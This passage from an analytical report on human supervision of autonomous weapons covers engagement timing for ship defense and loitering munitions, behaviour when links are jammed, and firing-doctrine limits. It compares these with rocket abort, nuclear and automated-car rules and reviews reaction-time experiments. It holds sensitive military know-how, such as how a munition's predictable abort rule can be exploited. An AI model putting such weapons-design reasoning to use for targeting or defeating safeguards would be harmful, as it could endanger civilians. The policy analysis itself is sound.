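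| Choice | Ship, four seconds short | Munition, seven seconds short |
|---|---|---|
| Better sensors | Detect the missile at 6.6 km, which may take a radar aircraft or links to other ships | Select the vehicle 700 m further out, which takes a better and more expensive camera |
| Built-in delay | Wait for the operator and intercept at 1.2 km instead of 2 km, with a greater risk to the ship | Circle for seven seconds before diving, while a vehicle at 15 m/s moves 105 m and may reach cover |
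| Human authorisation | Let a real missile through if the operator is late | Keep circling until the operator decides, and perhaps lose the target or run out of fuel |
| Narrower target types or areas | Fire automatically only at fast objects in certain directions, and respond more slowly to other missiles | Attack only certain vehicles away from civilians, and let other enemy vehicles escape |
| Fewer simultaneous attacks | Share the raid among several ships, which have to be nearby | Attack one after another, which warns the enemy |
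| No use in that condition | Rely on other defences or stay out of range | Use another weapon or give up the attack |

Better sensors can give the operator more time without slowing the response. The National Academies' *C4ISR for Future Naval Strike Groups* (2006) reports that earlier detection also increases the number of engagement opportunities. But a more powerful radar on the same mast can't detect a low-flying missile beyond the horizon, which requires a higher antenna, an aircraft or data from another ship.

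A ship can also save time by requiring fewer radar detections before it reports an object. *SSDS Mk 2 Combat System Integration* (Thomas, Bailey and colleagues, 2001) explains that many tracking systems report an object after detecting it on four out of seven radar sweeps. Requiring fewer detections creates more false tracks from random echoes, so the paper's solution was to accept two detections out of three if both showed nearly the same speed towards the ship, which random echoes rarely do. With a radar that sweeps every four seconds, an invented figure, two detections instead of four could save eight seconds, which is all the time the ship's operator needs. A faster interceptor would help less, because even one that arrived instantly would save only the 3.3 seconds of flight, and the ship is four seconds short.

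A built-in delay suits the munition much better than the ship, because the incoming missile keeps approaching while the ship waits. A better compromise for the ship may be to automate only defenses that can't hurt anyone in an aircraft, such as decoys. In one example, Prengaman and colleagues give decoys a 60% chance of diverting a missile. If the ship launches decoys automatically and the operator then approves a single interceptor with a 70% chance of success, the combined chance is 88%, assuming that the two work independently. This is close to the 91% from two automatic shots, and an airliner would face no interceptor unless the operator approved one. The ship would still have to detect the target at 6.6 km to give the operator time to check it, and false alarms would use up decoys.

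Restricting a weapon's targets and area of operation can make an operator's check less necessary. CNAS describes CAPTOR, a US deep-water mine from 1979 that released a torpedo when it detected a hostile submarine. Nobody could intervene once it was active, but its sonar ignored surface ships, there were no civilian objects at that depth, and friendly submarine crews knew where the mines were. The drawback was that enemy surface ships could pass over it unharmed. Few places on land are as free of civilians as the deep sea.

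If the target can move, the area a weapon has to search grows with time. The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile of the 1980s, another of CNAS's examples, searched the area that its target could have reached since launch. After half an hour, a ship sailing at 30 knots can be anywhere within 15 nautical miles of its starting point, an area of about 700 square nautical miles. After an hour, the area is four times as large. Halving the time removes three-quarters of the area in which the weapon could find the wrong ship, but requires the launching ship to be closer to the target or to have more recent information about its position.

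If no other option works, the weapon should not be available under those conditions. CNAS objects to a general rule that a person must always be able to deactivate a weapon, because commanders might instead use less precise, unguided weapons and cause more collateral damage. This objection is strong where the alternative is unguided artillery, but weaker where a commander could use a guided weapon that requires approval before attacking, or wait for a better opportunity.

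### When the link fails

Jamming or terrain can break the link between a munition and its operator during an attack. Designers have to decide before launch whether the munition will then continue or abort. If it continues, the operator cannot intervene, however slow the dive. If it aborts, anyone with an effective jammer can defeat it.

Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, describe "last mile" systems that continue the attack on their own when the connection to the operator fails, which several Ukrainian firms offer to counter Russian jamming. They call this a fail-safe because it protects the mission. The fail-safes described earlier stop the attack instead, so a buyer should ask which kind a manufacturer means.

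Suppose jamming interrupts 60 out of 100 attacks. Under an abort rule, all 60 are abandoned. If the munitions continue instead and misidentify 1% of targets, an operator who catches 70% of errors, as assumed earlier, would have prevented about 0.4 wrongful attacks. At a misidentification rate of 10%, the number is about four. Letting the munitions continue is therefore easier to justify when the targets are tanks in an empty area than when they are trucks on a public road.

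The misidentification rate is hard to know in advance. Wood and colleagues discuss the Cheongeom, a South Korean anti-tank missile that can capture fixed targets automatically in an emergency. Its software reportedly learned from more than 800,000 images. They calculate that this many images would make about four to nine hours of video, and question whether that is enough. The number of images alone doesn't show whether the training was sufficient, because software learns more from varied, well-chosen images than from continuous film. A force should measure the error rate in the conditions where the link is likely to fail.

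The munition could continue its attack through a brief interruption of the link. In the 50 m/s dive, the operator has 15 seconds and needs 12, so a command delayed by up to three seconds would still arrive in time. After a longer interruption, the munition would turn away. A designer could also let it finish an attack that the operator had explicitly approved before the link failed, but not one that the operator was still checking. This would allow some jammed attacks to be completed, though the vehicle may have moved or people may have come near it since the approval.

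A munition that aborts can climb, circle and try to reconnect, but the jammer then only has to work until the fuel runs out. The Harpy, an Israeli munition that attacks radars, shows how a defender can exploit a predictable abort rule. According to Sari, it attacks as soon as it confirms a radar signal, leaving no time for a person to intervene, and aborts automatically if the radar stops emitting. A radar crew can therefore save itself by switching off the radar. The attacker still benefits, because the radar can't guide missiles while it is off, but gains nothing similar when a jammer on a truck causes the abort.

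A swarm has more communication links that can fail than a single drone does. Wood and colleagues note that the behaviour of a single drone matters when it loses contact with the swarm or its leader. If the operator sends a stop command only to the leader, a drone that has lost contact with it won't receive the command. The lost-link rule should therefore depend on whether a stop command can reach each armed drone, and a connection to other drones should not count as supervision.

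### Enforcing the envelope

The Ship Self-Defense System enforces limits through software. The ship's officers write "doctrine statements" for sectors around the ship. Each statement lists the conditions under which the system may fire, such as the target's identity label, speed, altitude and closest approach, and specifies whether the system fires automatically or only recommends firing. In an example from Prengaman and colleagues, the system may automatically fire up to two short-range missiles at an object still labeled "unknown" if the object flies at 500 knots or more and meets the other conditions.

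The speed limit excludes an airliner approaching an airport, but it does not reliably exclude a friendly fighter or an airliner at cruising height, which can exceed 500 knots over the ground with a strong tailwind. Officers would need to add an altitude limit or require the operator's approval in sectors with such traffic. The speed limit would also prevent the weapon from responding automatically to a missile flying below 500 knots.

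More harmful actions also require more certainty. One false alert to the operators is allowed every 24 hours. The permitted rate of false automatic missile launches is 100 times lower than that of false recommendations to fire, although the actual rates are classified. Thomas and colleagues write that false automatic engagements must be "many, many years" apart. To achieve this, the software calculates how likely each radar track is to be false and waits for more detections if necessary. This mainly prevents firing at echoes that correspond to no object. An airliner produces an excellent track, and more detections only confirm that something is there. Preventing an attack on an airliner depends on identifying it, which Prengaman and colleagues treat as a separate and very serious problem.

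Software could enforce the time limit in a similar way. In the ship example, the time left before launch is the target's distance minus 3 km, divided by its speed. If a target at 300 m/s is 5.1 km away when the system selects it, seven seconds remain. The operator needs eight, so the software would switch to human authorisation, as in the model requirement, unless a doctrine statement made an exception. For munitions, the software could measure the link delay before each dive and refuse to start a supervised attack if the delay were too long or three other attacks were already under way. The limits need a margin for errors in the measured distance, speed and delay.

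How well software limits work still depends on who can change them. Officers on a ship with the system can switch it from a "normal" to a "sensitive" response, which lets it fire on less certain tracks. This is reasonable during a heavy attack, but a crew that leaves the setting on afterwards unintentionally widens the conditions under which the weapon may fire. A commander can require a second officer to approve the change and set it to expire automatically after an hour.

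*An Introduction to SSDS Concepts and Development* (Whitely, 2001) describes a fictional night attack on ships whose officers entered the doctrine earlier in the evening, on their commander's instructions. When the attack begins, the system alerts the officers, and they fight first in semi-automatic and then in fully automatic mode. Most of the human judgement takes place hours before the missiles arrive. The rules of engagement in the story are so restrictive that they effectively collapse the battlespace. In the timing formula, if a crew may not treat an aircraft as hostile until it fires, they cannot use some of the detection range, because the available time is counted only from the enemy's launch.

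Other limits exist only as procedures. The SPICE-250, an Israeli guided munition, can home in on its assigned target with or without human supervision. Sari reports that, according to the manufacturer, the user's own policy and rules of engagement determine whether it may attack something else when it can't find that target. This lets each force adapt the weapon to its needs, so two forces with the same munition can have quite different limits. A new order can also loosen a force's limits without any change to the weapon or any new test.

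Procedures are essential for conditions that the weapon doesn't measure. Software can keep a munition inside a set area and end its search after 30 minutes, but it may not detect that refugees have started using a road or that the operator has been on duty for 14 hours. A commander has to close the area or replace the operator. If the munition is already in the air, closing the area also requires a working link to it.

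## Time limits for human action in power plants, rocket launches and automated cars

Some civilian regulators already require companies to work out how long a person needs to act and to design the equipment accordingly. A safety officer at a US rocket launch may have a few seconds to destroy a rocket that has gone off course. Nuclear plant operators often have minutes or hours to reach a valve and turn it by hand. The driver of an automated car normally has at least ten seconds to take over before the car begins to stop by itself.

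### Rocket launches

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses commercial launches in the US. If a rocket heads towards people, an officer or a computer ends the flight by destroying the rocket or shutting down its engines, which the FAA calls a flight abort. The current rules are in part 450 of the federal aviation and space regulations. Larson, Ricketson and Wilde (2021) explain in *Workshop on Advisory Circular (AC) §450.108-1 Flight Abort Rule Development* that part 450 replaced several sections of detailed instructions in the older part 417 with one section that specifies the result a company must achieve. Part 417 was still in the regulations in February 2026, but companies that apply for a new licence follow part 450.

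The older rule, part 417 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), requires the company to establish the mean time between a rocket's violation of a flight rule and the moment when the safety system can end the flight. *14 CFR 417.221* (2006) also requires the company to work out how much this delay varies, and to include the officer's decision and reaction time as well as delays in tracking, data processing, displays and command equipment. Part 450 states the same duty in fewer words, requiring limits that account for the delay "including uncertainties".

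The FAA's *Flight Abort Rule Development* (2021), which the agency still listed as active in January 2026, describes one accepted way to do this. The company calculates where debris would fall if the rocket broke up at each moment of the flight. In the FAA's example, a rocket launched from Virginia flies over part of South America. Until 230 seconds after lift-off, debris from a breakup would fall in the sea. If the abort takes two seconds from start to finish, the company sets the limit at 228 seconds. A rocket may continue past that limit and over land only if its critical readings are normal.

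This reverses the timing condition for weapons, because the launch company moves the limit earlier until the delays fit. The FAA measures the delay until the abort takes effect, for example when the engines stop producing thrust, so a slow shutdown adds to the delay.

Hardware typically adds less than one second to the total delay, unless the designers lengthen it on purpose, for instance to let part of the vehicle escape first. According to the FAA, the officer's delay is usually the longest and is very uncertain. It depends on the officer's training and how many sources they must check, and it tends to be longer when the rocket seemed to be working normally just before the failure. The FAA recommends measuring it with simulated malfunctions, from the moment the display shows the violation until the officer starts the abort. Some officers learn to act before the rocket reaches the limit,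 which makes their delay negative.

An invented example shows why the variation matters. Suppose the officer and the equipment together take four seconds on average, with a standard deviation of one second. A limit at 226 seconds would allow for the average delay, but about half of all aborts would come too late. A limit at 224 seconds would reduce that share to about 2%, if the delays are normally distributed. An automatic system on the rocket typically has a standard deviation of 0.1 seconds, so it would need a margin of only 0.2 seconds beyond its average delay for the same protection.

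If companies set the limits too tight, they would destroy rockets that could still complete a useful mission. To prevent this, planners choose a delay, typically at least five seconds, and simulate a failure that turns the rocket off course as fast as physically possible. The limit must lie beyond the points the rocket could reach in that time, but before the points from which its debris could hit people. When no line satisfies both conditions, the FAA's advice is to "contain if you can, otherwise use risk", which means comparing the expected casualties for different limits.

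The officer also needs a rule for lost tracking data. A countdown starts when all tracking fails, and the officer aborts the flight when it reaches zero. The countdown's length depends on how soon the rocket could reach a dangerous position, but it should also be long enough that ordinary gaps in the signal don't trigger an abort. If the rocket is already threatening a populated area when the data stops, the FAA recommends waiting until a normally flying rocket would have passed the area. Destroying a healthy rocket there would drop debris on people who were otherwise safe.

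According to the FAA, a company does not need an abort system if it shows that a failure would cause sufficiently few expected casualties or that the vehicle is reliable enough.

### Nuclear power plants

Nuclear engineers give "credit" for a human action when they assume in a plant's safety analysis that someone will carry it out in time. ANSI's *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984), an early edition of the US standard ANSI/ANS-58.8, sets time tests that an action must pass to receive credit. If the action fails these tests, the plant needs automatic protection or a different design.

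According to an explanation from another early edition, reproduced by the standards catalogue GlobalSpec, the intervals are the minimum times that a plant's design must leave for operators to act, not target times for training. A crew should normally finish well before the interval ends. The current edition is from 2019, and the American Nuclear Society reaffirmed it in October 2024. The society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2024) covers methods for calculating, validating and tracking the time requirements for these actions.

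The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) report *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions in Response to Fire* gives a more detailed method. It was published in 2007 and was still on the agency's website in April 2026. The report covers older plants where two sets of safety equipment are in the same area and a single fire could disable both. The regulations require fire barriers, or enough distance together with detectors and automatic sprinklers or similar equipment. Some companies that run these plants have asked to rely instead on operators who work valves and switches by hand. The report is guidance for the staff who review such requests, not a binding rule.

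The *time available* runs from the first cue to the harmful consequence. The *time required* includes diagnosing the problem, collecting tools, walking to the equipment, doing the work and checking the result. An action is "feasible" if a crew can complete it within the time available, even if it succeeds in only one of three attempts. It is "reliable" only if it succeeds repeatedly, with different crews and in varying conditions.

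Suppose a fire would cause serious damage 30 minutes after the first alarm. In a demonstration, a crew takes four minutes to diagnose the problem and eight minutes to reach and close a valve. The action is feasible, but in a real fire the crew might meet smoke, a locked door or a stiff handwheel, and might have to work in breathing masks. The NRC therefore expects the plant to allow extra time for whatever the demonstration left out. In 2004, a panel of experts suggested doubling the demonstrated time, which would raise it from 12 minutes to 24, still within the 30 available. The NRC describes the panel's reasoning as useful but does not require doubling.

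If only 20 minutes were available, the action would still be feasible but would fall short of the doubled time. The plant could keep tools beside the valve, send more people or show that the 20 minutes was a pessimistic estimate. If none of this left enough time, the plant would need other protection, such as fire barriers with automatic suppression. The NRC also warns that its method may not work at all for complicated actions when the time available is "tens of minutes, at most", which is still longer than air defence operators usually have.

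Demonstrations are weaker evidence than they may seem. One established crew can perform the demonstration for the whole plant, and a margin of extra time is supposed to cover differences between crews. By the earlier arithmetic for weapons, a single success provides almost no evidence about the slowest 1% of responses. The plant relies on the margin to cover those responses, and the margin's factor of two comes from experts' judgement, not from a large sample of response times. Such limited evidence is more acceptable when a crew has several spare minutes to correct a mistake than when an operator has two spare seconds.

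The NRC cites a change from automatic to manual operation as an example of one that calls for a human factors review if it could be significant for safety.

### Automated cars

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake without continuous input from the driver. The first version (United Nations, 2020) allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h. The 01 series, which took effect in January 2023, allows up to 130 km/h and has no announced successor. OICA and CLEPA, the associations of carmakers and parts suppliers, proposed a seventh supplement to it in July 2026 (*UN R157*, 2026). The figures below come from the January 2023 text.

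When the car needs the driver to take over, it issues a "transition demand", a visual signal with a sound or vibration, and keeps driving. The warning must become more urgent within four seconds. If the driver still does not respond, the car starts a "minimum risk manoeuvre", normally at least ten seconds after the demand began. It switches on its hazard lights and slows to a standstill, aiming to brake no harder than 4 m/s². It should stop in the safest place it can reach, which may be the hard shoulder or, if it cannot change lanes, its current lane.

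For a planned event, such as a motorway exit, the car must issue the demand early enough that it can stop before the event if the driver does nothing. At 130 km/h, it covers about 361 metres in ten seconds and needs another 163 metres to stop at 4 m/s², so the demand must come at least 524 metres before the exit. At 60 km/h, about 201 metres are enough.

Ten seconds is a minimum wait, and the regulation does not assume that every driver will be ready by then. The next section covers experiments that show how much drivers' response times vary. The car may start the minimum risk manoeuvre immediately after a severe failure, and it must brake or swerve without waiting for the driver if a collision is imminent.

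The conditions of use limit how often the car faces a situation it cannot handle. The system works only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. The manufacturer must base the maximum speed on how far ahead the sensors can detect objects, much as the ship's radar range limited the speed of targets that an operator could check. Above 60 km/h, the car must also be able to change lanes during a minimum risk manoeuvre.

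The driver must stay in the seat with the belt fastened, and the car must check that the driver is available. It must have detected at least two separate signs of availability, such as blinking or deliberate head movements, within the past 30 seconds. Otherwise it issues a warning, followed by a transition demand at most 15 seconds later. Any film on the car's own screen stops as soon as the demand begins.

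Approval under the regulation does not automatically clear a car for use in every country. The British Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* describes how the agency reviews each approved system for evidence that the car can follow British traffic rules and that the manufacturer has validated it in Britain.

### A shared method

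Under all three sets of rules, someone defines when the harm becomes unavoidable, finds out how long people take to act, adds a margin, and automates the action or restricts operations if the total exceeds the time available. The rules differ in how much they rely on measurements.

| Field | Deadline | Time for people | Margin | If time is too short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket launch | Last moment when debris would miss protected areas | Tests with simulated malfunctions | Variation in the total delay | Set earlier limits or use an automatic abort |
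| Nuclear plant fire | Damage that prevents a safe shutdown | Demonstration by a crew | Extra time for what the demonstration left out | Change the task or install other protection |
| Automated car | For planned events, the place where the system can no longer drive | Fixed minimum of ten seconds | Enough distance to stop if nobody responds | The car acts by itself |

A fixed time limit works for cars because the car can stop by itself if the driver takes longer. The launch rules are a better model for weapons that rely on an operator to prevent harm, because those rules base the limit on measured delays and the course of each flight.

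Applying the nuclear margin to the earlier ship example would double the operator's time from eight seconds to 16 and raise the distance at which the ship must detect a missile from 6.6 km to 9 km. But if eight seconds were already the 99th percentile of operators' times, doubling it would count much of the variation between operators twice. The margin would then need to cover only what the test left out.

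### How far the comparison holds for weapons

Unlike a fire, an enemy can exploit the time a crew needs to respond. If an operator needs eight seconds, the enemy can choose faster missiles, fly them lower or launch several together. Against the earlier ship with a 10 km detection range, any missile faster than about 520 m/s would leave the operator too little time. A navy therefore has a reason to keep its operators' response times secret that a launch company does not have.

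The FAA's method offers a partial answer because it simulates the fastest turn physically possible rather than a typical failure. A navy can similarly plan for the fastest missile an enemy could have. But unlike a launch company, which knows its own rocket, the navy would have to repeat the calculation whenever the enemy bought a new missile.

Unclear evidence is a greater difficulty. A launch officer can watch a point on a map cross a line, and an automated car alerts its driver to take over, but a weapon's supervisor gets no such signal when the weapon misidentifies a target. The FAA lets officers abort an "obviously erratic" flight, but it does not let companies rely on this rule in the safety analysis, because nobody can specify exactly when a flight becomes obviously erratic. Nobody can specify exactly when an aircraft "looks civilian" either. Weapon supervisors would therefore probably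 need more time to respond than launch officers, even if they were equally well trained.

A practice used in some nuclear plants could reduce this problem. Operators there take certain protective steps as soon as they know where a fire is, without waiting to diagnose what it has damaged. An air defence crew could similarly suspend automatic fire whenever an unidentified aircraft entered a civil air route, and identify it afterwards. The crew would need much less time to act, but it would hold fire against some real threats.

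Holding fire is not always safe, and the civilian fields do not have a perfectly safe default either. A car that stops in a motorway lane is a hazard, and aborting a rocket over a city may kill people who would otherwise have been unharmed. Part 450 therefore forbids limits that would make an abort riskier for the public than letting the rocket continue. A loitering munition that can turn away and circle is in a fairly similar position to the car, but a ship that holds its fire under missile attack may lose its crew.

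The ship could in principle use the FAA's comparison of casualties too. Suppose a missile would kill 20 sailors on average if the ship held its fire, and an interceptor has a 70% chance of hitting its target. Firing at a missile then saves 14 lives on average, and firing at an airliner with 150 people on board kills 105. On average, firing saves more lives than it takes only if the chance that the object is an airliner is below about 12%. But the launch company compares two risks to the same public and can do so months before the flight, while the navy would be weighing its own sailors against the passengers. The ship's crew would also have to judge within seconds whether the chance was 5% or 20%, often with little more than a radar track and the lack of a transponder reply.

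## Experiments on how long people need to understand and overrule a machine

The operator's response time, T_H, is the time it takes to look at the alert, understand the situation, choose a response and enter a command. Researchers have mostly timed these steps with drivers who take over from an automated car. Experiments with simulated weapons are rarer, and most of those described below recorded mistakes rather than decision times.

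### How quickly people react

In a simulator experiment by Gold and colleagues in 2013, drivers busy with another task were asked to take control of their car five or seven seconds before it would hit a stationary object. On average, they looked up after 0.5 seconds, had their hands on the wheel after 1.5 seconds and checked the mirrors after about three seconds. *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (Lu, Coster and de Winter, 2017) cites these figures as background to its own experiment.

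Individual drivers vary much more than these averages suggest. According to the trade publication EE World, Eriksson and Stanton found that drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over when nothing urgent was happening. A car that waits only ten seconds, the usual minimum under UN Regulation 157, would begin to stop before the slowest of these drivers had taken over.

People respond faster in an emergency. *Take over!* (Lu, Happee and de Winter, 2020) cites simulator studies in which drivers took over after about one second on average in urgent conditions. It also cites Zhang and colleagues' 2019 meta-analysis of 129 experiments, which found that takeover time (the time until the driver grabs the wheel or presses the brake) depends on factors including the urgency of the situation and the type of warning.

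The short response times are a poor guide to how quickly a weapon's operator would intervene, because the operator gets no warning of a misidentification and has no reason to hurry until they suspect one.

A quick reaction doesn't mean the person is ready. In a 2016 experiment by Zeeb and colleagues, drivers who had been doing another task quickly looked at the road and took the wheel, but the task impaired their understanding of the traffic, and they kept less well to the centre of the lane. *Tunneled In* (2017) tested 30 drivers whose automation failed two, five or eight seconds before a curve, and concluded that drivers who are busy with something else need more time. A weapon supervisor who is talking on the radio might similarly press a button within two seconds without checking the target.

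### How long it takes to understand a scene

Lu, Coster and de Winter measured understanding separately from reaction. They showed 34 people, aged 20 to 31, animated clips of motorway traffic from a driver's seat. The clips lasted 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds and contained four or six other cars. After each of 24 clips, the participants placed the cars on a map from memory and marked whether each was faster or slower than their own. They had no time limit for answering.

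Longer clips improved almost everything, but people gained some kinds of knowledge much sooner than others. *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control* (Samuel, Borowsky and colleagues, 2016) reports a simulator study that compared drivers who had been in control throughout with drivers who took back control four, six, eight or 12 seconds before reaching a place where a hazard might be hidden.

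| What the person does or knows | Time needed | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Looks up from another task | 0.5 seconds on average | Gold and colleagues |
| Puts hands on the wheel | 1.5 seconds on average | Gold and colleagues |
| Checks the mirrors | About 3 seconds on average | Gold and colleagues |
| Knows which lanes the cars are in | No clear gain after 3 seconds | Lu and colleagues, 2017 |
| Knows how many cars there are | Little gain after about 7 seconds | Lu and colleagues, 2017 |
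| Detects a hidden pedestrian hazard as reliably as a driver in control | At least 8 seconds | Samuel and colleagues |
| Knows where the cars are | Little gain after about 12 seconds | Lu and colleagues, 2017 |
| Knows which cars are faster or slower | Still improving at 20 seconds | Lu and colleagues, 2017 |

Speed took longest to judge because people can do so only by watching a car's position change. The speed differences were also small, at 4.5 or 9 km/h, and participants would presumably have noticed larger ones sooner. An air defence operator has a similar problem telling whether an aircraft is climbing or descending. The display shows altitude at a glance, but unless it also calculates the trend, the operator has to compare several readings.

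ARI, a US advocacy group that proposes a five-second minimum for human decisions, cites the 2017 experiment as evidence that people need at least roughly three seconds to build even minimal awareness, and that meaningful gains continue up to about seven. The experiment gives only weak support for the three-second threshold. Participants remembered lanes better after three seconds than after one, but the researchers tested nothing in between, so the improvement could have come at any point between the two. Three seconds was also the minimum in a pilot study in which seven people stopped the clip when they felt ready to take over. They generally considered 12 seconds sufficient.

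The seven-second figure matches the study's conclusion about counting cars, but the detailed results are less clear. Between three and seven seconds, the average improvement in counting was only about a tenth of its standard deviation across participants. Between seven and 12 seconds, it was more than half a standard deviation. The difference between seven and 20 seconds was also about half a standard deviation and narrowly missed the strict threshold for statistical significance. With so few participants, missing that threshold is not good evidence that people stop learning after seven seconds.

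Participants who felt they had too little time did not do significantly worse at placing the cars than those who felt they had enough. A test team should therefore measure operators' performance rather than rely on asking them whether they had enough time.

### Choosing the right response

Once drivers know where the other cars are, they still have to make a good decision. In a 2020 experiment, Lu and colleagues showed similar clips to 32 students aged 22 to 29. In 16 of the 28 clips, a car ahead had stopped in the participant's lane. After each clip, participants had five seconds to choose whether to steer left, steer right, brake or do nothing.

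When clips lasted three to nine seconds, participants answered correctly in about 95% of those without a hazard and 75–80% of those with one. They did badly on both kinds when clips lasted only one second. The published counts break down the errors in clips with a hazard, combining all viewing times.

| Answer | Number of responses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 388 | 76% |
| Braked although a lane was free | 76 | 15% |
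| Did nothing | 18 | 4% |
| Steered towards an occupied lane | 16 | 3% |
| No answer within five seconds | 14 | 3% |

Only 14 of the 124 failures were late answers. Most of the wrong answers were to brake, a cautious choice because it reduces the force of a crash. Few participants did nothing, which is the mistake most like accepting a wrong target. However, a stationary car straight ahead is far easier to notice than an airliner with a faulty transponder.

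Viewing time beyond three seconds did little to improve decisions about the hazard. The researchers suggest this was because the cars blocking an escape route became apparent only at the end of each clip. The same would happen in the earlier example, where the aircraft's transponder starts to reply only after the weapon has selected the aircraft.

Response time also included the time participants took to choose an answer after the clip ended, which averaged 2.1 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.4 seconds between participants. If an operator needs three seconds to understand a display and two more to decide, a three-second window is too short.

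Some participants made the correct decision but misremembered the scene. In clips where cars blocked both neighbouring lanes, the correct response was to brake. Among the participants who braked, 24% later failed to place a car in the left lane and 19% in the right. They may have decided correctly without understanding the whole scene, or understood it and then forgotten. Only a test of the operator's decisions can therefore show whether the weapon meets its requirement, though a quiz about the display can help explain the operator's mistakes.

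When the clips lasted only one second, hazards drew participants' attention away from the rear-view mirror. At the end of the clip, 10% were looking in the mirror if there was a hazard, compared with 48% if there was none. An operator who has one second to look at a threatening track may similarly ignore the rest of the display, including information that would show the track is harmless.

### Old data and unreliable aids

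A soldier's decision about whether someone is an enemy is closer to a weapon supervisor's task. Bryant and Smith (2011), in *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*, studied this decision in a computer simulation. Volunteers from a Canadian defence laboratory's staff and students and from local universities guarded a checkpoint while friendly and enemy soldiers walked into view one at a time. The volunteers had to shoot only the enemies. Each soldier's weapon, uniform, way of walking and rifle aim showed which side the soldier was on.

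In one experiment, 24 volunteers had to shoot enemies but not friendly soldiers. They did this without help, with a light on the rifle that turned blue when they pointed it at a friend, and with a map that showed friends as blue dots. With either aid, they shot fewer friends and more enemies. In another experiment with 24 volunteers, the dots on the map were ten seconds out of date in two of the four rounds. The volunteers shot more than 90% of the enemies in every round, but they shot friends significantly more often when the dots were out of date.

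Telling the volunteers about the delay made no significant difference. If a friend walked at 1.5 m/s, a figure invented for illustration, they would be 15 metres from their dot after ten seconds. A volunteer who saw a soldier with no dot nearby could easily conclude that the soldier was an enemy. To avoid this mistake, the volunteer would have needed to work out where each friend had gone since the last update. The delay did not significantly reduce the volunteers' measured ability to tell friends from enemies, but it made them more willing to shoot at both.

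A similar delay in a weapon's sensor data would shorten the operator's time to intervene. It could also lead the operator to the wrong conclusion, for example if the display shows where an aircraft was ten seconds ago. A requirement should therefore set a separate limit on the age of the data, even when the operator has a long time to intervene.

Bryant (2013), in *Impact of civilians on the effectiveness of blue force tracking*, repeated the experiment with another 24 participants and added civilians to the scene. A ten-second delay again led participants to shoot more friends, but it did not affect how often they shot civilians. The map tracked only friendly soldiers, so even when accurate it could not directly identify civilians. An up-to-date map still helped overall, though less than in the earlier experiments. An aid that helps a weapon supervisor recognise friendly aircraft may therefore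 do little to protect airliners.

An aid can also change the number of mistakes without changing the response time, so timing alone does not measure its full effect. Kogler (2003), in *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, varied how well participants could see and how reliable a rifle-mounted identification device was. Both factors significantly affected how many friendly targets the participants shot, but the device caused no practical increase in average reaction time.

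Faster responses are not necessarily better. In *Blue force tracking for dismounted soldiers*, Ho, Tombu and colleagues had 36 participants lead a simulated infantry section with an accurate tracking map, an inaccurate one or none. The participants engaged the enemy faster when they had tracking. A weapon programme that measured only speed would count this as an improvement in T_H, whether or not the participants chose the right targets.

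These experiments can't show how many seconds a soldier needs to understand and overrule a machine. Bryant and Smith did not analyse response times, because they couldn't tell when a volunteer first noticed a figure. They varied the age of the data but not the time volunteers had to decide, so their results do not support a particular minimum decision time. ARI nevertheless cites the study alongside the driving experiment.

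### Watching several objects

The earlier calculation for an operator with several munitions assumed that each alert takes five seconds, however many there are. Experiments on attention suggest that this is optimistic. Lu, Coster and de Winter cite a 1988 finding by Pylyshyn and Storm that people can track up to five moving objects at once. They also cite a 1997 experiment in which Gugerty showed people 18- to 35-second driving scenes with three to eight cars. The more cars there were, the worse people remembered their positions.

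Gugerty's participants remembered the most hazardous cars best. This is sensible for a driver, who can usually ignore a car that is falling behind, but less helpful for an operator who has to find one wrong label among ten. The operator needs to check a friendly aircraft that the system has labelled hostile, but on the display it looks like an enemy aircraft.

An operator who has to watch more than about five objects will probably lose track of some. They may then have to work out the situation again at each new alert, which takes longer than checking an aircraft they have been following. A programme could test this by repeating the same misidentification with two, five and ten objects on the display, and use the results to limit how many objects an operator may watch.

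### Whether more time prevents wrong acceptances

In the earlier risk example, the operator accepted 30% of the system's errors even with unlimited time. The experiments suggest that extra time sometimes reduces this share.

More time helps when the evidence is already visible but hard to spot. Lu, Coster and de Winter cite a 1988 study in which Oestmann and colleagues showed X-ray images to radiologists. In a quarter of a second, the radiologists detected 70% of the obvious cancers and 30% of the subtle ones. With unlimited time, they detected 98% and 74%, so they still missed about a quarter of the subtle cancers. The drivers in the study by Samuel and colleagues also detected hidden hazards more often with eight seconds than with four.

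Extra time helps much less when the evidence appears late, as in the 2020 driving experiment, or when the display is wrong. An operator who looks at an outdated map for longer still sees the dots in the wrong places, unless the map updates or the operator checks another source.

Suppose a longer window eliminates late responses and also helps the operator recognise more errors, reducing the wrongly accepted share from 30% to 20%. In the example with ten misidentifications, the expected number that nobody stops would fall from about 3.4 to 2.0. Eliminating late responses alone would reduce it only to 3.0, so measuring only late responses would miss most of the benefit.

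None of these experiments varied how long people had to reject a machine's wrong recommendation. ARI cites a 2004 paper by Cummings for the claim that automation bias increases when people have less time to decide. That is plausible, because checking a recommendation takes longer than accepting it, but the driving and rifle experiments don't show how large the effect would be for someone supervising a weapon.

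### How much the operator changes the outcome

An operator can respond in time and still have little influence on what the weapon does. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) propose measuring this influence by how well the system's classification of an object predicts whether the weapon will attack it. The operator contributes nothing if the classification always predicts the outcome, and determines the outcome entirely if the classification doesn't help predict it.

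For a weapon that classifies objects and leaves the final decision to a person, the formula is

Responsibility = H(Z | Y) ÷ H(Z)

where Z is whether the weapon attacks and Y is the system's classification. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For an event with probability p, it is

H = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

An event with a 50% chance has an entropy of one bit, and an event that is certain has an entropy of zero. H(Z | Y) is the average uncertainty about the attack that remains once the observer knows the classification.

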